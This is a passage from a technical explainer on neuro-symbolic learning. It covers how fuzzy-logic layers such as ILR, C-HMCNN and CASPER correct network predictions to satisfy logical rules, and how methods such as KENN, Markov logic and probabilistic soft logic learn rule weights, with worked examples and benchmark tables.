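| Gödel | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.1, 0.2, 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Łukasiewicz correction for the clause is the smallest, but the corrected prediction still violates the rule after rounding. Even with a target of 1, the correction only moves Smokes(Anna) to 0.77, Friends(Anna, Bob) to 0.67 and Smokes(Bob) to 0.43, which round to Anna smoking and her friend Bob not smoking.

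Lowering a truth value mirrors raising one, by De Morgan's law. To make an "and" less true, Gödel and product operators reduce only the smallest input, while Łukasiewicz operators reduce all of them.

The product formulas give the smallest possible sum of absolute changes. Daniele and colleagues found that the same pattern, raising the lowest inputs of an "and" to a common level and raising only the highest input of an "or", is optimal for a large class of t-norms. Minimizing the straight-line distance instead requires solving a polynomial of degree 2n for the product, which has no simple solution.

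For "if a, then c" with Gödel's or Goguen's implication and a target of 1, raising c to the value of a is a minimal correction. They warn that c is often the wrong value to change, as in the raven example.

### Iterative Local Refinement

Most formulas combine several connectives. Iterative Local Refinement (ILR) gives up on an exact answer and corrects one connective at a time:

1. In the forward pass, compute the truth value of every part of the formula, from the atoms up.
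2. Set a target for the whole formula.
3. In the backward pass, go from the whole formula down to the atoms. At each connective, use the minimal refinement function to turn its target into targets for its parts.
4. If an atom appears more than once and receives different targets, keep the one that changes it most.
5. Repeat with the new truth values until the formula has stopped getting closer to its target for a couple of rounds.

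The backward pass resembles backpropagation, but it passes down target values instead of derivatives. An example is the formula "not A, and (B or C)", evaluated using Gödel operators at A = 0.6, B = 0.3 and C = 0.5, with a target of 0.9 for the whole formula.

| Part | Forward pass | Target in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whole formula | min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Not A | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.9 |
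| A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B or C | max(0.3, 0.5) = 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Both sides of the "and" are below 0.9, so both get 0.9 as their target. For "not A" to reach 0.9, A must be 0.1. For "B or C", raising C, the higher of the two, is enough. The result is A = 0.1, B = 0.3 and C = 0.9, which gives the formula a truth value of exactly 0.9 after one round, and no smaller change would reach that value.

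(The published pseudocode compares the proposed truth values in step 4, not the changes. That would leave A at 0.6 in this example, so the comparison must be between changes.)

The clauses conflict in the three-atom formula from earlier, (A or B) and (not A or C), where gradient descent from A = 0.4, B = 0.2 and C = 0.1 moved A back and forth forever. With a target of 1, ILR would raise A to 1 for the first clause and lower it to 0 for the second. It keeps the larger change, so A becomes 1. In the next round the first clause is already true, and ILR raises C to 1 for the second, which solves the formula with a total change of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. This is not the closest solution, because setting A to 0 and B to 1 would have required a total change of only 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2.

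Daniele and colleagues also tried averaging the conflicting proposals, but found that it took much longer to converge. They also tried moving the target gradually, closing only a tenth of the remaining gap in each round. In the worked example, this would make the first target 0.45 instead of 0.9.

Each round takes time proportional to the length of the formula. The problem is NP-hard, so a method this fast can't be guaranteed to succeed in general. All the steps are differentiable except at isolated jumps, so ILR can serve as a network's last layer during training, and the targets can be learnable parameters.

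### Gradient descent at prediction time

Semantic-Based Regularization has an older procedure for correcting predictions, collective classification. It uses gradient descent on the predictions themselves while the network's parameters stay fixed. In the version that Daniele and colleagues used for comparison, the quantity to minimize has roughly this form:

(gap between the formula's truth value and its target) + α · (distance from the original predictions)

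This method works for any formula whose operators have usable gradients, but it has all the vanishing-gradient problems described earlier. It doesn't guarantee that the corrected predictions satisfy the formula, and someone has to choose α. If the gap is squared, the formula is a single atom and α is 0.1, the minimum is 0.05 short of the target, because moving any closer would increase the distance term by more than it reduces the squared gap. The procedure also has to be run again for each new set of predictions, and Semantic-Based Regularization doesn't use it when training the network.

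Daniele and colleagues compared ILR with gradient descent on random satisfiability problems with 20 atoms and 91 clauses of three literals each, using random starting truth values and a target of 1. For gradient descent, they used the Adam optimizer, took the logarithm of the product "and", and removed the lower bound of 0 from Łukasiewicz's "and". Without gradual targets, ILR always converged within two to five rounds, far sooner than Adam.

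- With Łukasiewicz operators, both methods reached the target, and ILR stayed closer to the original values. This is the easy case, where values of 0.5 are enough.
- With Gödel operators, neither reached it. ILR with the full target ended up with worse truth values than it started with, while gradual targets made it about as good as Adam.
- With product operators, ILR failed to reach the target. Adam raised the average truth value to about 0.5, and they recommend it for complicated product formulas.

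They then kept only the first 20 clauses. ILR with the full target now reached a truth value of 1 with all three kinds of operator, while Adam still failed with Gödel's. With the other two, ILR needed far fewer steps than Adam and made smaller changes.

The simplified problems are much easier. A random assignment satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so about 70,000 of the million possible assignments should satisfy 20 clauses, but only about five or six should satisfy 91. The benchmark includes only solvable problems, so its true average is a little higher. Daniele and colleagues argue that background knowledge is usually closer to the easy case. That seems plausible for rules such as "dogs are animals", but much less plausible for a rule that a set of map cells must form a path.

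### Adding digits

Another test used ILR as a layer during training. The network received two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum. The rules had the form "if the first digit is 3 and the second is 2, the sum is 5". ILR kept the digit predictions fixed and started every possible sum at 0. With Gödel's implication, a single round gives each sum the truth value of its best-supported pair of digits. For example, if the network gives 0.9 to the first digit being 3 and 0.7 to the second being 2, the sum 5 gets at least 0.7.

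The table gives the accuracy on sums. DeepProbLog is a system that calculates exact probabilities from logical rules.

| Method | 30,000 training pairs | 3,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 ± 0.5% | 92.2 ± 1.6% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 96.8 ± 0.5% | 92.2 ± 0.8% |
| ILR | 96.7 ± 0.5% | 93.4 ± 1.7% |

The differences are too small to rank the methods. The comparison also leaves out runs that got stuck, about one in 30 for ILR and one in five for Logic Tensor Networks. In a stuck ILR run, the network read every digit as one too high or one too low, so the sum was right only when the two errors cancelled, which happened about half the time. Since ILR couldn't change the digits, the test shows that gradients can pass through the layer, but not that its corrections improve predictions.

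*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to rules about time. In a test with four symbols and sequences of up to 20 images, each showing only one symbol, the system recognized 60.5% of the images after 4.3 minutes of training. A fuzzy automaton recognized 25.3% after 44.6 minutes, and two of its five runs hit the one-hour limit. Direct evaluation with product operators, described earlier, has since done far better.

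### Layers that guarantee the rules

A layer can guarantee a rule if its output formula makes violations impossible. The simplest case is a class hierarchy. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced C-HMCNN, which gives each class the highest output among that class and all its subclasses. If the network outputs 0.8 for Dog and 0.6 for Animal, the layer raises Animal to 0.8. No class can then score higher than a class that contains it, so the predictions obey the hierarchy at any threshold. Raising the parent class in this way is the correction for Gödel's implication with a target of 1.

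The layer needs a special loss. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the network outputs 0.3 for Dog and 0.1 for Animal. The layer raises Animal to 0.3 to match Dog. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss is then −1.9 for Dog and 0 for Animal, so training would raise Dog and leave Animal unchanged. The problem is worse in a deep hierarchy. If a false class has ten true superclasses that all score lower, ordinary cross-entropy raises the false class's output whenever it is below 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore ignore subclasses that are false for the picture when they compute the loss for a true class. In the cat example, the derivatives become 1.4 for Dog and −10 for Animal, so training lowers Dog and raises Animal.

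C-HMCNN had the best score on 17 of 20 data sets, most of them about gene functions, with up to 4,130 classes. *GHiML* (2026) still describes it as the predominant framework for this kind of task. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended it in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) to rules whose conditions can include "not", as long as no atom depends on its own negation through a chain of rules. CCN+ (2024) accepts propositional rules more generally and clamps each output to the interval the rules allow.

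*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduces a layer that corrects whole combinations of labels instead of single truth values. The layer multiplies the network's probability for each combination by 1 if the combination obeys the rules and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, suppose the network gives Raven a probability of 0.9 and Black 0.2, independently. The rule "if Raven, then Black" removes the most likely combination, a raven that isn't black, which has a probability of 0.72. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.28, gives 0.64 for a black raven, 0.29 for something that is neither, and 0.07 for something black that isn't a raven. The layer doesn't need the independence assumption, because the network can also supply probabilities in which the labels depend on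 each other.

Disjunctive refinement layers are for rules about quantities whose allowed values have gaps, such as "x is below 1 or above 2". *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* classes them as an extension of this approach to non-convex constraints, where a point between two allowed points may be forbidden.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, November 2026) introduced a layer for outputs that choose one of several values, such as a colour. The layer goes through the outputs in a fixed order and works out which values the rules still allow given the earlier choices. If the highest-scoring value is allowed, nothing changes. Otherwise, the layer raises the score of the best allowed value just above its competitors. With 0.3 for yellow, 0.5 for red and 0.2 for blue, and a rule that requires yellow, it averages yellow and red to 0.4 each and adds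 a tiny margin for yellow. Averaging erases the difference between the two scores, so part of the gradient disappears. An extra loss term that penalizes the size of the correction restores the missing gradient.

The order determines which prediction changes. With Raven at 0.9 and Black at 0.2 again, Raven stays true and Black has to become true if Raven comes first, whereas Black stays false and Raven has to become false if Black comes first. A developer who picks the order is in effect choosing between modus ponens and modus tollens for every object.

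| Layer | Rules it accepts | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-HMCNN | "Every A is a B" | No violation at any threshold | One maximum per class |
| CCN+ | Propositional rules | Outputs obey the rules | Needs a separate atom for every possible value |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Propositional rules | Violations have probability 0 | Linear in the size of a circuit, which can be exponentially large |
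| Disjunctive refinement layer | Rules about quantities, including "or" | Outputs obey the rules | Has to handle several separate allowed regions |
| CASPER | Propositional rules about categories | The chosen values obey the rules | Preparation can grow exponentially with the number of linked outputs |

Konathala and colleagues compared three of these layers on maps from the game Warcraft II, where a network had to predict the shortest weighted path from one corner to the other. A method timed out if it needed more than five seconds per training example. The table gives percentages of test maps.

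| Method | 12 × 12 map: cheapest path | Valid path | 30 × 30 map: cheapest path | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 59.7 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ | 74.2 | 100 | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 | 100 |
| CASPER in training only | 57.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| CASPER at prediction time only | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 | 100 |

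Applying the rules at prediction time to a network trained without them gave nearly all the benefit. On the large maps, every path was valid, but 88% were not minimum-weight paths. The semantic probabilistic layer may have timed out partly because the test encoded a path as a walk over time steps, since Ahmed and colleagues did use their layer on Warcraft maps.

On sums of handwritten digits, both older layers timed out with 16 digits, while CASPER handled 1,024, taking about four minutes per pass through the training data.

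### When the guaranteed rule is false

Suppose a developer gives C-HMCNN the rule "every bird is a flying animal". For a picture of a penguin, the network correctly outputs 0.98 for Bird and 0.03 for Flying animal. The layer then raises Flying animal to 0.98 to satisfy the rule, so the final output wrongly classifies the penguin as a flying animal with high confidence.

More labelled penguins can't fix this, because the layer keeps the output for Flying animal at least as high as the output for Bird, so training can't lower the first without lowering the second. If b is the output for Bird, the lowest possible loss on a penguin is −ln b − ln(1 − b), which is smallest at b = 0.5. Training therefore pushes both outputs toward 0.5, and the network no longer clearly classifies penguins as birds, as it did before. A semantic probabilistic layer with the same rule gives the correct labels a probability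 of exactly 0, so the loss on every labelled penguin is infinite.

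## How the weight of a rule is learned

A rule loss adds a penalty of w · (1 − t) to the loss on the labels, where w is the rule's weight and t is its truth value. Gradient descent can't learn a sensible w from this total, because the derivative with respect to w is 1 − t, which is never negative. Every training step therefore lowers w unless the rule is already completely true. If the developer rules out negative weights, w ends at zero. Otherwise w becomes negative, and breaking the rule then lowers the loss. This happens to a true rule such as "dogs are animals" as well as a false one such as "dogs are fish", because the labels don't appear in the derivative.

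Van Krieken and colleagues' objective subtracts w · t instead, so the derivative with respect to w is −t and w grows without limit.

Forcing the weights of several rules to add up to 1 doesn't help either. If a softmax produces the weights, the derivative of the weighted loss with respect to rule i's logit is wᵢ · (loss of rule i − weighted average loss). Training then moves all the weight to the rule that the network satisfies most easily, which may be a trivial one. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (Daniele and Serafini, 2020) lists the need to know such weights in advance as one of the main drawbacks of rule losses.

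### Putting the weight inside the prediction

In KENN, the weight scales a clause's correction to the logits, so it changes the prediction and the labels can judge it. The derivative has two factors. For an atom with corrected output y′, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the corrected logit is y′ − label. The corrected logit changes with w at a rate equal to the atom's softmax share, with a minus sign if the atom appears negated. So:

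∂loss/∂w = sum over labelled atoms and their groundings of (y′ − label) · (± share)

In the earlier example with a weight of 1.5, Smokes(Bob) had a share of 0.844, and the layer raised its truth value from 0.50 to 0.78. Suppose only this atom has a label.

- If Bob doesn't smoke, the derivative is (0.78 − 0) · 0.844 = +0.66, so gradient descent lowers the weight.
- If Bob smokes, it is (0.78 − 1) · 0.844 = −0.19, so the weight rises.

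At this weight, one exception counts about 3.5 times as much as one confirmation. The two balance when 78% of the people in Bob's position smoke, which is exactly the truth value that the layer predicts. In general, if a fraction q of them smoke and the base network's logit stays at 0, the weight settles where σ(w · share) = q:

w = ln(q/(1 − q)) / share

| Share of cases in which the conclusion holds | Weight |
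|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0 |
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 5.4 |
| 100% | grows without limit |

When q is below 50%, the balance point would be a negative weight, which KENN doesn't allow, so the weight stays at zero and the clause has no effect. The weight can increase again later, because the average derivative at w = 0 is share · (0.5 − q), which becomes negative once q rises above 50%.

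Cases to which the rule doesn't apply hardly affect the weight. If Anna and Bob are almost certainly not friends, Smokes(Bob) has a share of only 0.05, so its label can't produce a derivative larger than that. Labels on other atoms also add small terms to the derivative. For example, a label that Anna smokes adds +0.016, because the layer had slightly lowered the truth value of Smokes(Anna).

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the base logit stays at 0, since the base network trains at the same time. If all the training cases looked like Bob's, a base logit of 2.2 with a weight of zero would fit them just as well as a base logit of 0 with a weight of 2.6. Which solution is learned depends on the people without smoking friends. If half of them smoke and the base network has no friendship data, its logit has to stay near 0, and the rule's weight has to rise to fit cases like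 Bob's. If 90% of them smoke too, the base logit rises to 2.2 and the weight falls to zero, even though the rule is right as often as before.

A KENN weight therefore measures how much a rule adds to a particular base network. This is consistent with the near-zero weights Werner and colleagues found on Citeseer, where the graph network could already use the citations.

Unlabelled objects complicate this further. Daniele and Serafini describe a citation network in which unlabelled papers take part in training through their links. If a labelled AI paper is linked to an unlabelled one, a high weight lets the network get the labelled paper right by classifying the unlabelled one as AI. They compare this effect to that of a rule loss, because both reward predictions that satisfy the rule. A weight can therefore also rise because of links where no label confirms the rule.

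### Comparing observed and expected counts

Markov logic avoids the collapse by normalizing. It gives each world y, meaning an assignment of true or false to every atom, the probability

P(y) = e^(w · n(y)) / Z

where n(y) is the number of groundings that hold in y, and Z is the sum of e^(w · n) over all possible worlds. Training maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the observed world:

ln P(data) = w · n(data) − ln Z

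With the first term alone, w would grow forever. The derivative of ln Z is the average of n over all worlds, weighted by their probabilities, so:

∂ ln P(data)/∂w = observed count − expected count

The weight rises if the rule holds more often in the data than the model expects, and falls if it holds less often. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the variance of n, the number of times the rule holds, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. *Weight Learning in a Probabilistic Extension of Answer Set Programs* (2018) makes the same point for a related language.

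If A and B are the only atoms, the rule "if A, then B" holds in three of the four possible worlds. With weight w, the model therefore assigns it a probability of 3eʷ/(3eʷ + 1), which is 0.75 at w = 0. If the rule holds in 90% of the observed cases, the derivative at w = 0 is 0.15 per case, and the weight rises to ln 3, or about 1.1. If it holds in 75% of them, the weight stays at zero, because a world chosen uniformly at random would satisfy the rule just as often. If it holds in 60%, the weight falls to −0.69.

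The expected count is the hard part to compute. For fourteen people, Smokes and Friends have 14 + 196 = 210 atoms, which gives about 10⁶³ worlds. *Lifted Weight Learning of Markov Logic Networks Revisited* (2019) uses a shortcut that takes polynomial time if no sentence has more than two variables, as in the smoker rule.

A more common approach, which *Markov Logic Networks in the Analysis of Genetic Data* (2010) uses, is to predict one atom at a time from its Markov blanket, the atoms with which it shares a grounding. Suppose n₁ groundings hold if the atom is true and n₀ if it is false. The derivative for that atom is then:

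(label − predicted probability) · (n₁ − n₀)

This is KENN's derivative with the signed softmax share replaced by a difference in counts. The error has the opposite sign because Markov logic maximizes a probability and KENN minimizes a loss. *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same approximation, with a graph network filling in the unobserved atoms. Replacing the rules with neural networks that score whole worlds leaves the same difficulty, because training still needs averages over the model's own worlds (*Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks*, 2026).

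### Relational Neural Machines

Marra, Diligenti and colleagues (2020), in *Relational Neural Machines*, combine this model with a neural network. If zᵢ is the network's logit for atom i and yᵢ is 1 when that atom is true, a world's probability is proportional to

exp(sum of zᵢ · yᵢ + sum over rules of w · n(y))

With no rules, each atom is true with probability σ(zᵢ), as in an ordinary classifier. With rules, the derivative for each weight is again the observed count minus the expected one. To avoid adding up all worlds, Marra and colleagues treat every grounding as independent of the others, which leads to an exact formula for the weight:

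w = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(n⁺/n⁻)

Here a is the fraction of groundings that hold in the training data, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of true-or-false assignments that satisfy and violate the rule. When "if A, then B" holds in 90% of groundings, the weight is ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3, as before. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy the smoker clause, so it needs to hold in more than 87.5% of groundings to get a positive weight.

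The formula is quick to compute, but it compares the data with a world where every assignment is equally likely, rather than with the network's predictions. The weight also depends heavily on which groundings are counted. Suppose x smokes and is a friend of y in only 20 of the 196 pairs of people, and y smokes in ten of those 20. The rule is then no better than chance where it applies, yet it holds in 186 of the 196 groundings and gets a weight of 0.98. If the formula counts only the 20 relevant pairs and treats only whether y smokes as unknown, the weight is zero.

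When some labels are missing, training repeats four steps, starting with all weights at zero:

1. Run the network to get the logits.
2. Find the most probable values of the unlabelled atoms under the current weights.
3. Recompute the weights from the labelled and unlabelled atoms together.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's parameters.

Step 2 is a search over true-or-false assignments, which Marra and colleagues approximate by gradient ascent on fuzzy truth values. The system repeats this search at prediction time, which makes it much slower than KENN.

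The loop can also raise a rule's weight based on values that the loop itself filled in. Suppose a two-atom rule has 100 groundings, 20 of them are labeled, and 18 of those satisfy the rule. The labels alone give a weight of 1.1. If step 2 then fills in values that satisfy the rule in the other 80 groundings, the rule holds in 98 of 100 and its weight rises to 2.8, without any new evidence.

### Probabilistic soft logic with neural predicates

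Probabilistic soft logic keeps truth values between 0 and 1 and penalizes each rule by its weight times the degree of its violation. *NeuPSL* (2022) extends it to use the outputs of neural networks. The system predicts the truth values with the smallest total penalty. Finding them is a convex problem, which is much easier than searching over true-or-false assignments.

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a rule's weight is the rule's expected violation minus its observed violation, and the expectation is again intractable. *Probabilistic Similarity Logic* (2012) replaces the expectation with the violation at the most probable state, a common approximation that can lose a lot of information.

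Suppose it is certain that Anna smokes and is Bob's friend, and let y be the truth value of Smokes(Bob). The smoker rule has a violation of 1 − y. A second rule, "people don't smoke", has a violation of y. The predicted y minimizes w₁(1 − y) + w₂y, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two rules, so it is 1 if w₁ is larger and 0 if w₂ is larger.

Now suppose that 90% of people like Bob smoke. While w₁ is larger, the smoker rule's average violation is 0.1 in the data and 0 in the prediction, so training lowers w₁. Once w₁ drops below w₂, the predicted violation jumps to 1 and training raises w₁ again. The weights hover around equality, and they would do the same if only 60% of these people smoked. The exact expectation would put w₁ about 10 above w₂. (A realistic model has more rules and a different network output for each person, which should soften the effect.)

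*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) reformulates the search as a regularized quadratic program and shows how to differentiate through its solution. The rule weights and the network can then be trained together by minimizing a loss. The weights are part of the predictor, as in KENN, but each prediction requires solving an optimization problem that involves all the rules at once.

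### Tuning weights on held-out data

The weight in a rule loss can still be learned from data if a separate, outer optimization sets it. The inner optimization trains the network with the weight fixed. The outer optimization then adjusts the weight to reduce the network's error on labelled examples that weren't used in the inner training. This error doesn't include the rule penalty, so setting the weight to zero doesn't automatically reduce it.

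The simplest method is to try several values for each weight and keep the best. Marra and colleagues did this for Semantic-Based Regularization when they compared it with their own system. Trying every combination of five values for the six topic rules in Citeseer would take 5⁶ = 15,625 training runs, so in practice related rules often have to share one weight.

Held-out data for choosing a rule's weight can also be scarce. Marra and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data. In their smallest setting, that is about 33 papers, so one paper changes the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The accuracies of two candidate weights often differ by less than that.

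Gradients can replace the repeated runs. After one training step of size η, the network's parameters have moved by −η · (g_labels + w · g_rule), where the two g's are the gradients of the loss on the labels and of the rule loss. If g_held-out is the gradient of the held-out error, the derivative of that error with respect to w is approximately:

−η · (g_held-out · g_rule)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so the weight rises if a step toward satisfying the rule also reduces the error on held-out examples. However, the effect of one step is weak evidence of the rule's effect over a whole training run, and calculating the derivative over many steps takes much more time and memory.

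### A teacher that applies the rules

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, use the rules to produce training targets. They call the network the student. A teacher corrects the student's predictions toward the rules, and the student learns partly from the labels and partly from the teacher. If the student gives label y a probability of p(y), the teacher's probability is proportional to

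p(y) · exp(−C · λ · (1 − r(y)))

where r(y) is the truth value of the rule if y is the label, λ is the confidence in the rule, and C is a constant.

One of their rules is that a movie-review sentence containing "but" should have the same sentiment as the part after "but". Suppose the student gives the sentence a 0.4 probability of being positive, but gives 0.9 to the part after "but". With the operators Hu and colleagues chose, the rule has a truth value of 0.95 if the label is positive and 0.55 if it is negative. With their settings of C = 6 and λ = 1, the teacher's probability for "positive" is 0.88.

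The teacher adds C · λ · (0.95 − 0.55) = 2.4 to the student's logit, much as a KENN layer would. Unlike a network with a KENN layer, the student can make predictions without the rules after training. The teacher's influence starts small, because the student's early predictions are poor, and grows during training.

| Method | Accuracy on movie reviews |
|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 87.2% |
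| Rule applied only after training | 87.9% |
| Corrected predictions trained directly on the labels | 88.3% |
| Student | 88.8% |
| Teacher | 89.3% |

In the third row, the underlying network scored only 85.1% by itself, less than the network without the rule. Hu and colleagues think this made its predictions for the part after "but" less reliable. The same could happen with any rule layer, since training only optimizes the combined output of the network and the layer.

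The gap between student and teacher is larger when a rule connects several outputs. In a task that involved finding names in text, where rules forbid certain tag sequences, the F1 score was 89.6 without rules, 89.8 for the student and 91.1 for the teacher. The student still predicts each tag mostly on its own, so it can't fully imitate corrections that depend on neighbouring tags.

Hu and colleagues set λ by hand, to 1 for soft rules and to infinity for strict ones, and name learning it as future work. Choosing λ to make the student and teacher agree would bring back the collapse, because they agree perfectly at λ = 0. Fitting the teacher's own predictions to the labels would work better. The derivative of the log-probability of the correct label is then

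C · (r(correct label) − expected r under the teacher)

which is the observed-minus-expected rule again. In the example, it is +0.29 if the review is really positive and −2.1 if it is negative.

### Learning which rules to use

Sometimes the system must learn whether to use a rule at all. Bizzaro and Daniele give each candidate for a gap in a formula a gate between 0 and 1, with exactly one gate above 0.5. Each candidate has a learnable number. The system subtracts the average of the two largest numbers from all of them, which leaves only the largest one positive, and then applies the sigmoid to get the gates. For example, the numbers 1.0, 0.4 and −0.5 give gates of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.23.

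The gap then has the truth value of "gate 1 and candidate 1, or gate 2 and candidate 2, …", with minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". If the candidates have truth values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the minimums are 0.2, 0.43 and 0.23. The largest is 0.43, which rounds to false, as does the 0.2 of the chosen first candidate. A gate of 0.57 therefore selects a candidate as completely as a gate of 0.99 does. The gate's value doesn't indicate how strong or reliable the rule is, and the resulting formula can't express that a rule holds 90% of the time.

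A developer can make a rule optional by offering the constant "true" as the alternative. Choosing "true" drops the rule. Ten optional rules give 1,024 possible rule sets. The way the options are written also affects the search, because listing a candidate twice makes the system more likely to choose it.

Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, a company white paper about a logic engine for graphics processors, give each rule a probability instead. Several rules with the same conclusion combine as a "noisy or":

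P(conclusion) = 1 − product over the rules that apply of (1 − σ(wₖ))

If two rules with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 apply, the conclusion has a probability of 1 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. The formula treats the rules as independent causes, each of which may or may not produce the conclusion.

Dubrovin and colleagues tested this on records of ship movements, trying to reproduce a handwritten definition of when two ships meet at sea. Weighted rules reached an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for a search that kept or dropped whole rules. They also trained three versions of the weights, one with repeated passes over the data, one in a single pass in order of time, and one in a single pass in reverse. In one part of the data, the top rule's probability was 0.65, 0.59 and 0.84, but all three versions made identical predictions.

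The reason is that this rule was always the only one with a probability above 0.5, and the others together never reached that threshold. The weighted mixture was in effect a single hard rule, so it outperformed the other search by finding a better rule, not by combining several.

When the engine selects rules outright, it does not use the trained weights. Dubrovin and colleagues argue that a coincidental rule can fit the training data perfectly while a correct one fits loosely, so they score each candidate on held-out data instead. In the ship test, a candidate also had to beat a threshold derived from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. If no candidate is good enough, the system returns no rule. They used F1 as the score because fewer than 1% of the ship records were meetings, so a rule that never applied would have been over 99% accurate.

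### Two numbers for one rule

In *Π-NeSy*, Baaj and Marquis (2025) argue that a single weight can't represent both the certainty of a rule and the certainty of its converse. They use possibility theory, where the certainty of a statement is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Each rule "if p, then q" has two parameters, r and s. The rule is certain to degree 1 − r, and "if not p, then not q" is certain to degree 1 − s.

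Suppose the network's output makes p fully possible and "not p" possible to degree 0.1. If the rule's uncertainty r is 0.2, the possibility of "not q" is the larger of r and 0.1, so q is certain to degree 0.8. If r is 0.05, the larger value is the network's 0.1, so q is certain to degree 0.9. Because the system takes the maximum, the two uncertainties don't accumulate as they would if it multiplied probabilities.

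The network first learns its concepts from labels. The method then finds the rule parameters, such as r, by solving equations like "the larger of r and 0.1 equals the target". If the target is 0, this equation has no solution, so the method adjusts the targets to make all the equations solvable, keeping the largest single adjustment as small as possible. Changing this target to 0.1 is enough, and any r up to 0.1 then solves the equation. Because only the largest adjustment counts, r isn't an estimate of how often the rule fails, and one bad example can matter as much as many.

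Baaj and Marquis say they don't use gradient descent because the minimum and maximum functions have sharp corners. Bizzaro and Daniele, however, train such functions by gradient descent using noise.

### The same data, different weights

In Markov logic, if a rule has weight w, a world with one more true grounding of the rule is eʷ times as probable. In KENN, a grounding multiplies the odds of one atom by at most eʷ. In a noisy "or", σ(w) is the probability that the rule produces its conclusion when it applies. These quantities can differ even for one simple rule.

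In this example, the rule is "if A, then B" and there are 100 cases. A is true in 20 of them, and B is true in 18 of those 20. The table gives the best-fitting values for two versions of the other 80 cases. The KENN values apply when A is a known input that the base network can't see.

| Quantity | B true in 50% of the other cases | B true in 90% of the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic weight, with no other formulas | 2.8 | 2.8 |
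| Markov logic weight, with separate weights for A and B | 2.2 | 0 |
| KENN weight | 2.2 | 0 |
| Rule probability, with no other rules | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rule probability, with a second rule that always concludes B | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last column, B is equally common with and without A, so the rule is true but doesn't help predict B. Whether the rule's weight reflects this depends on what else the model contains. With separate weights for A and B, the Markov logic weight is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of B with and without A. The formula from Relational Neural Machines gives 2.8 in both columns.

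Daniele and Serafini suggest generating random clauses, training KENN with all of them, and treating those that keep a high weight as newly discovered knowledge. This could find clauses that help a particular network. But a weight of zero wouldn't show that a clause is false, since the network may already have learned the same thing.

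## How learned weights cope with wrong or partly true rules

Daniele and Serafini say that if the training data contradict a rule, KENN "learns to ignore it". How far a learned weight can do this depends on what is wrong with the rule. The numbers below use the balance formula from the previous section, with a base logit of 0 and the whole correction going to the conclusion.

A false rule, such as "dogs are fish", is the easiest case because every labelled dog lowers its weight, but the weight may still fall slowly. Suppose the network gives a dog a logit of 3 for Dog and −5 for Fish, and the weight is 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is 0.064. If the network grows more certain and the Dog logit rises to 6, the derivative drops to 0.008. The network has compensated for the rule, so further training on the labels does little to reduce the weight. In an unfamiliar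 picture where both logits are 0, the remaining weight still lowers the probability of Dog from 0.5 to 0.44 and raises that of Fish to 0.56.

A rule with exceptions gets a weight that reflects how often its conclusion holds. If the conclusion holds in 90% of cases, the weight is 2.2 and the layer predicts the conclusion with a truth value of 0.9 for every case, including the exceptions.

A rule can also hold less often in use than in training. Suppose it held in 90% of training cases but holds in only 50% of new ones. If the network learned to predict with probability 0.9 that the rule holds, its average cross-entropy on the new cases is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a network that ignores the rule and predicts 0.5. The weight can't adapt because new inputs come without labels.

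Finally, the rule may be true and the labels wrong. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, a rule without exceptions seems to hold 75% of the time, and its weight settles at 1.1 instead of growing without limit. The rule is weaker than it should be but still useful. *ANDRE* (2026), which introduces a system that learns rules from scratch by gradient descent, reports recovering the rules with up to 25% of the data mislabelled, depending on the task. Systematic errors do more damage. If annotators leave out the conclusion in most of the cases where it is true, the weight goes to zero.

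### Six rules about citations

The main test of KENN's learned weights uses Citeseer, with one rule for each of six topics: if a paper has the topic, so do the papers it cites. The base network takes only the words in each paper as input. Daniele and Serafini trained it on 10% to 90% of the papers, with 500 runs per setting, each on a new random split.

The task had two versions. In the inductive version, the training papers and test papers form separate graphs, with the citations between them removed. The transductive version keeps all the citations and hides only the test labels. With 10% of the papers used for training, KENN raised accuracy from 54.4% to 60.1% in the inductive version and to 65.2% in the transductive one. With 90%, it raised accuracy from 75.9% to 76.8% and 80.8%, respectively.

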